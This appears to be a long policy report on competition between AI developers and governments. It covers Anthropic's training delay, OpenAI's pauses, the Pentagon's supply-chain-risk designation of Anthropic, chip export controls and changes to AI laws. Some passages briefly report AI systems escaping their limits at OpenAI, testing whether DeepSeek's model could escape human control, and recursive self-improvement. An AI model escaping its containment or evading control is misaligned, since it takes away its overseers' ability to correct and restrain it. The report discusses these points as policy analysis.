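On the day Altman and Brockman published their essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January. He said the delay was not prompted by an incident or a credible suspicion of one. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from the teams that train and run its models to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over 100 to that work. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This work is part of the safety tax, because the people doing it could have been making the next model more capable.

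Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. By those figures, six weeks is half of a three-month lead over an American rival and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Smaller research projects continued throughout the delay, and Anthropic would lose less ground if it could make up the time later.

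If American developers are usually only a few months apart, as Amodei describes, Anthropic may seldom have the "significant lead" that would oblige it to delay a dangerous model under its February policy. In November, it therefore seems to have done more than the policy required. This reflects well on the company, but it also means that the policy was a poor predictor of its conduct, and it could decide differently in future.

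The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Safety work is exempt. If a developer produced a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research for about 12% of the time, and researchers could still use the previous model. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would keep the newest model out for half to three quarters of the time.

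Anthropic's pause on general releases is harder to assess. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. A pause that starts just after a release costs the company little until the next model would have been ready. However, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described the company's delays in launching models, both internally and commercially, as costly. He also presented the voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking a promise.

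### Did rivals follow?

Amodei has long argued that one careful company can start a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way this might work. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that competition also drives a real race to the bottom, and that a company can best push others to improve when it leads, although its lead speeds up the whole field.

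In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that candidates may praise a practice only because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also thinks the "top" is still far too low. If so, Anthropic would be encouraging its rivals to build superintelligence sooner in return for safety practices that wouldn't make it safe.

The best test so far is Anthropic's September promise to admit embedded evaluators. These are outside experts who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic made the promise alone, and within days Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. By October, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had agreed to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. The six developers that signed a White House accord at the end of September were also encouraged to admit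 evaluators.

The promise has been hard to keep. Mowshowitz welcomes the access both companies have given but says it falls short of what employees have, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Competition can therefore weaken even a measure that rivals have agreed to copy.

In November, OpenAI published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, which Anthropic had not done. OpenAI proposed it as a common yardstick for agreements to slow down. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki admitted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Disclosure also has risks, since in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, learning that a rival is close can make competitors in a decisive race more reckless.

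Altman said in September that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make its best models much more capable, and he hoped others would develop their own. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He thought older company policies had focused too much on finished models and too little on what could go wrong during training. If he is right, the time allowed for tests just before release, which the *Financial Times* reported on in 2025, has become a less complete measure of how careful a developer is.

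Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed that the whole industry needed to slow down. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he pointed instead to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. A company can reasonably prefer to judge each of its models separately rather than coordinate with others, but its competitors then have no assurance that it will hold back next time.

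In September and early October, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released or announced at least five new models: Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing that it was slowing down. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, a partisan site that opposes Amodei's proposals.

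This count doesn't show that the pauses failed, because developers had trained the September models before most of the pauses began, and a delay in training now affects releases months later. Amodei and Altman had also said that they wanted slower progress rather than a halt. But the releases make it unlikely that the companies were already holding back together, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can when each watches the other. Rivals were quicker to copy outside scrutiny than to copy delays, and Anthropic announced its six-week delay too recently for anyone's response to be clear.

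Chinese developers have also started to copy some safety practices. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes independent tests, and Moonshot has reduced the hacking abilities of one of its models. DeepSeek hired outsiders to check whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Thorbecke attributes the change to debates abroad and pressure from officials at home. These steps weaken the claim that Chinese developers will ignore safety whatever American developers do, though none of them amounts to a pause.

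### Competition and other explanations

The strongest evidence that competition weakened safety commitments comes from what the companies themselves wrote. OpenAI's April 2025 clause refers to another developer's conduct, and Anthropic's February 2026 clause refers to its lead. Competition is the simplest explanation for this wording. The shortened tests are weaker evidence, because better tools could also have reduced the time.

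The gap between what Anthropic does alone and what Amodei wants a law to require also looks like an effect of competition. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* describes the 14-day wait as a sign of the pressure from investors to keep pace. If Amodei thinks everyone should wait 60 to 90 days, the other 46 to 76 days could be what he thinks would put Anthropic at too great a disadvantage if it acted alone. However, Anthropic's rule applies to every new model that advances the frontier, whereas the proposed law would apply only to a much more capable one. Amodei has also said that Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

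Security incidents are the best explanation for OpenAI's pauses. The company slowed down after its systems escaped their limits, and it used the time to strengthen those limits. A developer might do this in any market, because a system it can't contain endangers its own business. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would give up speed to protect outsiders. Incidents are a weaker explanation for Anthropic's delay in November, because Amodei denied that one had caused it. He had written in September, however, that every frontier developer should act as if OpenAI's incident had been its own.

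Amodei's view of the risk had also changed in other ways. A few weeks before the announcement, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If faster progress convinced Amodei that safety work was falling behind, Anthropic might have delayed even without the incidents. But it also gave the company a commercial reason not to delay, because a developer improving twice as fast can gain more from an extra six weeks.

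Selling shares to the public could have made Anthropic more cautious or less. The company raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against profit. It released two frontier models that month and announced its delay 11 days after the listing. Anthropic may have chosen this order to have impressive products on sale before the listing, or it may simply have finished the models in early November.

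Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on the day it announced a six-week delay to its next AI model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that this happened while AI safety advocates who had once been the company's allies were increasingly criticising it. If shareholders had expected the delay to let a rival take the market, the price should have fallen. But AI shares had recently dropped sharply, and Anthropic's had dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before, so part of the rise may have been a recovery. To isolate the effect of the announcement, an analyst would have to subtract the change in similar companies' shares on the same day.

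Another explanation is political. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027, and Amodei published his principles for a law about a month earlier. A company that expects regulation may adopt the rules early to shape them or to avoid harsher ones. This could explain the timing of his proposals, but it is a poor explanation for OpenAI's August pause, which dealt with an immediate technical problem.

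Several of these causes probably operated together. Companies would have to release more information to show how much each one mattered:

| Explanation | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| Competition | Planned tests become shorter after a rival announces a launch |
| Security incidents | Delays follow incidents, mainly at the company responsible, and end once it has fixed the fault |
| Share offerings | Safety spending changes around the listing, but not at similar companies without one |
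| Expected regulation | Internal plans change when the chance of a new law changes |
| Changed views of risk | Dated risk assessments worsen before a delay, whatever rivals are doing |

The most useful figure would be how long developers test each model, but it would take a long time to gather enough releases to compare. Suppose that testing times typically vary by 20 days around their average, and that a rival launch around the same time shortens them by 10 days. Researchers would need about 63 releases close to a rival's launch and 63 others to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At September's rate of about five models a month, that would take about two years.

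They could learn much faster by comparing each model's planned testing time with its actual testing time, which would remove most of the differences between models. If the gap between the two typically varied by only 10 days, about 16 releases in each group would be enough, or roughly half a year's worth. Embedded evaluators are best placed to collect these dates. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that Amodei's proposal would let them see internal risk assessments and publish their findings with limited restrictions. The evaluators would need to record each testing plan before the rival's announcement, so that a company could not rewrite its schedule afterwards and claim that it had always intended to finish early.

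## Governments as promoter, customer and supplier

Developers choose how much care to take with safety, but governments can change the consequences of that choice. The United States has made winning the AI race a national goal, punished a company that refused a government request, and decided who gets the fastest chips.

### How the race became American policy

In January 2025, days after returning to office, President Trump signed an executive order called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". In July, the White House published a fuller policy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), under the title "Winning the Race". Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in his opening statement, and three senior officials wrote in the introduction that the race was "America's to win". One of them, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, called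 winning "non-negotiable" in the press release, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

*White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the three pillars of the White House's plan as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Much of this has no direct bearing on safety. For example, getting a building permit sooner doesn't make a developer test a model less carefully. The goal of coming first matters more, because a government that has promised to do so has to count any delay as a loss, even one that prevents an accident.

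Trump kept to this goal after Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace. In late September 2026, CBS News quoted him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he signed the voluntary safety accord with AI companies, so he opposed a slowdown but not all safety measures.

### Can talk of a race start one?

In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned about this kind of language seven years before the Action Plan. They examined the risks of describing AI as a race and those of an actual race, which include cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They didn't claim the talk was baseless, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership.

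The stag hunt at the start of the report shows how talk could start a race. With those payoffs, a country should be cautious only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be cautious too. Suppose China puts this chance at 70%, then lowers its estimate to 60% after American officials promise to win. China should now race, although neither the technology nor the payoffs have changed. American officials can then cite China's acceleration as proof that they were right. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same promise would make no difference.

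The effect of governments' talk of a race is hard to test, since they tend to increase spending on the race at the same time. The missile gap is a better-documented case, in which politicians' claims about a Soviet lead outlasted the evidence for it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay that criticises American policy, quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race with China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2025, according to the essay, he had become a staunch supporter of winning it. The race narrative may have persuaded him, but so may Chinese developers' rapid progress.

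Ó hÉigeartaigh's later paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) disputes the claim that the United States and China are racing to AGI.

### Is China racing to AGI?

China is clearly competing for leadership in AI. Its State Council has set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its leaders consider AI critical to economic and military power. It is much less clear that the government is trying to build AGI before the United States does to gain a decisive advantage.

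The Cairo Review essay argues that the companies behind China's most advanced models are civilian, have few or no military links, and concentrate on civilian uses. In its view, officials in Beijing know about the American idea of a decisive advantage but have probably not thought through its implications. Spending estimates support this view. They put American investment in AI at over $700 billion in 2026 alone, compared with about $200 billion in China over the previous decade, though they may not count the same things.

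The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, found in 2021 that most of the Chinese military's AI equipment suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. A civilian developer's work therefore may not stay civilian. Some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, also say openly that they want to build AGI, and the Chinese government could adopt that goal later or pursue it in secret.

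Some people reply that the rivalry is real whatever it is called. Even *The Great AI Game: The Race That Isn't One*, a paper from the Austrian institute oiip, describes the states and firms that control AI infrastructure as using many policies to keep their advantage over competitors. A Chinese model that is very good at hacking would threaten American companies even if its developer had never thought about AGI.

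How risky it is for the United States to slow down depends on the kind of rivalry it has with China. If China mainly wants AI for its factories and hospitals, an American developer that delays its most powerful model by six months may lose some sales. If China is close to a system that would let it dominate other countries, the same delay could be disastrous. The public evidence supports the first description better than the second, so it justifies competition and strong security but not the claim that slowing down is too dangerous.

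### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The models' terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, still gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department also awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

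That autumn, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

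Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that none of the department's many other vendors had raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

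Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks, Axios reported. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought the agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater".

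On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws, which led to two court cases. The next morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the decision, emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers the Washington case up to Anthropic's request for a rehearing, and Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports the government's response.

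| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California suspends the measures challenged there |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, leaves the other designation in force |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
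| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government asks the court to refuse |

The courts reached different results partly because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" that might sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority in the Washington case held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, even without bad intent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The ruling covers work for the Defense Department but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

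Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the designation stands. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

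### Did the Pentagon punish restraint?

The two courts disagreed about what the government was punishing. Lin found that the department had objected mainly to Anthropic's public criticism. She pointed out that the department had accepted the same restrictions for two years and had said nothing about a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The D.C. Circuit's majority found that the cause was Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term. The court had already suggested this in its April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes.

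The ruling that favoured the government makes the case stronger evidence that a buyer can penalise restraint, because on the majority's reading the restrictions themselves were enough to bring the penalty. On Lin's reading, a developer might avoid the penalty by keeping its restrictions but staying quiet about them.

The threatened penalty was far larger than the lost contract. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers asked the company how the measures would affect them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's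 later claim that the blacklisting had already cost it billions.

These are the company's own figures, from a dispute in which showing harm helped its case. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical about the claimed damage to Anthropic's reputation, since the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion after the ban. That rise doesn't prove the ban was harmless, because Anthropic might have been worth even more without it. Still, the company's success shows that a developer with many private customers can survive losing a government as a customer. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have had to give in.

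In the stag hunt, a penalty like this lowers the payoff of being cautious alone. If that payoff falls from 0 to −1, a developer needs to be 75% confident that its rival will be cautious, up from 67%. Hegseth's remark about other vendors shows how competition strengthened the government's position. He could threaten to leave because someone else was willing to supply the department.

But the case doesn't yet prove a race to the bottom. Anthropic kept both restrictions, and outsiders dispute how far OpenAI's agreement differs from what Anthropic wanted. In the same month, Anthropic narrowed its pledge to pause dangerous development, but there is no clear evidence that the Pentagon's pressure caused the change. The disputed restrictions also limited what a customer could do with a model, whereas most arguments about racing concern how carefully a developer tests and secures it.

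The department had rewarded some kinds of care. It vetted Anthropic's security, and it still tests each new Claude model before approving it for use. It wanted a supplier that could keep secrets and a model that worked, but it objected to limits on its own conduct. This resembles the earlier prediction that officials in national projects will keep the safeguards that help them win and resist those that could stop them.

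The government has a serious case that commanders need to know a system will do any lawful task they give it, and that elected officials, rather than a company, should decide which lawful tasks the military performs. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had once suggested the department could call them in real time to seek an exception, which would work badly in battle. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose.

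This is a good argument for choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but a weaker one for Hegseth's attempt to stop every military contractor from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government also had to give up its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivering it, although the majority thought the company's control over training and updates was enough.

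On CNBC, Michael described the restrictions as covering battlefield management and weapons development, well beyond the two uses in the California court's account. Claude was useful in war despite the restrictions. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites a report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and Freedom Bunker cites CNBC's report that Claude supported American operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

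The ruling could affect other companies even after this dispute ends. National Law Review warns that, under the majority's reasoning, the government could designate a software supplier merely because the supplier can cut off a customer that doesn't pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, feared that officials could use the power against any contractor whose restrictions they disliked. Developers may therefore avoid restrictions they would otherwise have chosen. However, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so some of its rivals' staff saw the penalty as a threat to them too.

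### Chip controls and the length of the lead

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It later extended the rules to more chips, equipment and companies. Supporters hope that slowing China's developers will give American ones enough of a lead to be careful. Opponents expect the controls to make China try harder, which would leave American developers with less time.

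Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, made a version of the first argument in May 2025, when he said that people had exaggerated the abilities of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but that it "might become a closer competitor" if it could get as much computing power as it wanted. As with a national project, a longer lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to use the extra time to work on safety.

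An essay in The Cairo Review objects that the controls have encouraged China to build its own supply chain. Huawei is trying to remake the country's chip industry, and China has retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths. The essay also argues that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise consider.

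DeepSeek released two impressive models, V3 and R1, in late 2024 and early 2025, more than two years after the US restricted chip exports to China. Opponents of the export controls treat this as evidence that the controls failed. Supporters can reply that DeepSeek would have done even better with unrestricted access to chips. Neither side can observe how China would have developed without the controls. China was already subsidising its chip industry before 2022, so it would probably have sought independence from American suppliers anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

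Both effects could be real but arrive at different times. Suppose the controls slow Chinese AI development by 20% for 30 months, which adds six months to the American lead. China then begins to make enough chips of its own to advance 10% faster than it would have without the controls. It recovers the six months after another 60 months, and from then on the American lead is shorter than it would have been without the controls. Under these invented figures, the controls help the United States if the decisive period comes within seven and a half years and hurt it if that period comes later. People who expect AGI soon therefore have more reason to support export controls than people who expect it in the 2040s.

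Hostility matters as well as time, because it can make a trailing rival more willing to gamble, as in Stafford and colleagues' model. The controls may also have made international cooperation on AI safety harder, but they did not prevent it. The Cairo Review claims that American policy has blocked progress on an international system for AI safety, but its own account suggests that this is too strong. Britain began a series of international safety talks in 2023, after the first controls, and the essay credits these talks with much progress over 18 months. China presented its own network of safety institutes in Paris in February 2025.

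American policy has also been inconsistent. In May 2025, the Trump administration withdrew a Biden-era rule on chip exports worldwide. The month before, it had banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet earlier rules, but it allowed them again that summer. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) observes that the administration has repeatedly reversed itself on restricting trade. Such reversals could combine the disadvantages of restricting and allowing sales, because the threat of a cutoff gives China a reason to become self-sufficient while continued sales help its developers keep up.

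### Paying for computing power

A government that helps its own developers get computing power faces a similar uncertainty, because they could use it to move faster or to do safety work. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the extra computing power makes AGI safer only if few firms are competing.

The United States has relied mostly on private money. Trump announced the Stargate project in January 2025 with OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and other investors, who planned to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure by 2029. The government has largely contributed political support and faster approvals to such projects. Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, praised the Action Plan's support for infrastructure and permitting reform in a statement archived by The American Presidency Project. Faster approvals help every developer building data centres but don't require any of them to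 spend more on safety.

With private investment this large, ordinary public subsidies would have little effect on the pace of the race. A billion dollars would add only about 0.14% to the estimated $700 billion of American investment in 2026. The same billion could make a large difference to university researchers and nonprofits that study safety and can't afford to experiment on large models. Who receives public computing power may therefore matter more than how much the government provides.

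Giving developers public support on condition that they use it for safety might not work, because they can spend the money it saves them on something else. Suppose a developer already planned to spend $100 million on computing power for safety research. If the government pays for that computing power, the developer can spend its own $100 million on training a more capable model. Requiring the developer to spend more on safety than it had planned would prevent this, but officials would need to know how much it had planned to spend. There is little direct evidence of how public support has affected developers' safety work.

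### Testing and early warnings

Governments can also work with developers in ways that make AI safer without making it arrive sooner. Britain and the United States created AI safety institutes after the British government held its first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The institutes test developers' models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. These tests can find problems that a developer missed, and no developer falls far behind its competitors by cooperating if they all do. But both institutes depend on developers' consent, so a company in a hurry could give them less time or access.

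A similar exchange took place over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic briefed senior officials in several agencies before making the model available outside the company, and later gave government partners access. It also offered national security customers free help securing critical software. By April, the White House was discussing further collaboration with Anthropic, which it had tried to exclude two months earlier. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair weaknesses in software.

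Early access of this kind gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers find them. It may also give a government a reason to want more powerful hacking tools. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations, so a model that a government first tried for defence could later become part of an arms race.

Both institutes have changed their names and priorities. In February 2025, the British one became the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus further towards crime and national security, and away from issues such as bias. The shift narrowed its work but did not make the success of British companies its main purpose.

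The American institute has moved further towards promoting competitiveness. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also told it to oppose foreign rules that unnecessarily burden American technology. It still tests models for risks to national security. In September 2025, it published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. That finding may well be correct, but a body with both jobs has less reason to publicise similar faults in an American model. Publishing results from the same tests for every major developer would make any bias much easier to detect.

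## How AI laws and agreements have been weakened, strengthened or blocked

Governments compete over AI rules as well as over chips and computing power. If each weakened its rules for fear that others would, they would be in their own race to the bottom, like the American states that loosened their company laws in the 1890s. A weaker law does not prove that such a race is happening, because a government may also drop a rule because it was badly written or unpopular.

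### Why strict rules might retreat or spread

Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold describe a contest on two levels in *AI Regulation: Competition, Arbitrage & Regulatory Capture* (2025). Governments use their laws on AI, privacy and intellectual property to promote national interests. Companies respond strategically, and may move work to wherever the rules are loosest (regulatory arbitrage) or get officials to write rules that suit them (regulatory capture).

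A government can limit arbitrage by applying its rules to everything companies sell in its market, wherever they made it. But if every country does this with different rules, companies must build several versions of a product or abandon some markets. Lancieri and his co-authors think this could push countries with similar interests to agree on common rules, though the stakes may lead others to set rules on their own. They therefore expect regulatory blocs and isolated countries as well as pressure to weaken rules.

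The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that competition can spread strict rules rather than weaken them. She calls this the Brussels effect, after the seat of the European Union (EU). A company will follow a large market's rules worldwide if it can't afford to lose that market and making one product for everyone is cheaper than making a separate version for that market.

AI fits this theory only partly. A developer trains one model for the whole world, so if it finds a flaw while testing for Europe, it can fix it for everybody. But it can also release the model elsewhere first. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* mentions complaints that the EU's AI Act delays new models for 450 million Europeans. During such a delay, people in other countries use a model that may not yet meet the European requirements.

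A government may also loosen its rules because it wants its developers to win, even if no company has threatened to leave. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even as a security policy, because it would work only if the resulting lead lasted, regulation slowed innovation a lot, and faster development made the country safer.

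His best evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gave up its safeguards for speed might gain only a brief lead. A supporter of deregulation could argue instead that, with so small a gap, the country would lose first place after even a short delay. The disagreement is over whether a few months in first place would bring a lasting advantage.

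Abiri's evidence that regulation barely slows innovation is weaker. He cites a study in which financial technology companies raised 15% more money after entering a regulatory sandbox. A sandbox lets companies test products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed, so the study doesn't show that investors like strict rules.

### Europe's postponement

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. Some of its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. These duties include managing risks, keeping records and making sure people can oversee the system. They were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices that already need safety approval. In 2026 the EU delayed these dates by 16 and 12 months, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, the change took effect on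 27 July, six days before the first deadline.

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. It said the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late, and some member states had not yet appointed regulators. These are good reasons to wait regardless of what other countries do. But the Commission also presented the delay as part of a plan to cut costs and make European companies more competitive, which is closer to what one would expect in a race to the bottom.

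The Commission originally wanted the duties to start soon after the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan around, so companies will get the full delay even if the standards are ready early.

The same law made the AI Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also kept the separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must evaluate their models, test them against attacks, secure them and report serious incidents. Those duties matter more for a race between frontier developers than rules on hiring software do, so Europe has retreated mostly on other risks. A second postponement after the standards were ready would be much stronger evidence of a race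 to the bottom.

### Washington and the states

The Trump administration has argued that regulation would slow American innovation and help China, and it has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describe the main attempts, by the administration and by Congress, to override state laws:

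| Date | Attempt | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws, and denying some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones | In force, but no court has settled how far it can go |
| March 2026 | A White House request for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not passed one |
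| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission statement that federal law overrides conflicting state AI laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would bar new state duties on developers in three areas | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |

None of these attempts has produced a federal statute, but pressure can weaken state laws without one. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. Before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, says the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure was not the only cause, since Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and Colorado had already postponed it in 2025, before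 the executive order.

Other states have gone the opposite way. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 and the laws California adopted in September 2026 are further examples.

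New York also weakened its RAISE Act after the legislature passed it. The version passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the highest fine to $3 million and brought the text close to California's. The resulting law requires disclosure but gives the state no power to stop a dangerous release. Copying between states can therefore weaken strict rules as well as strengthen lenient ones.

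#### A minimum or a maximum

The effect of a national law depends on whether states may go beyond it. Suppose that three states require 10, 30 and 60 days of testing before a release, and Congress chooses 40 days:

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 10 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Federal moratorium with no replacement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One national rule | 40 | 40 | 40 |
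| National minimum | 40 | 40 | 60 |

A national minimum, or "floor", prevents states from undercutting one another without weakening any state's protection. A single national rule also prevents undercutting and gives companies one set of requirements, but it forces states with stricter laws to weaken them.

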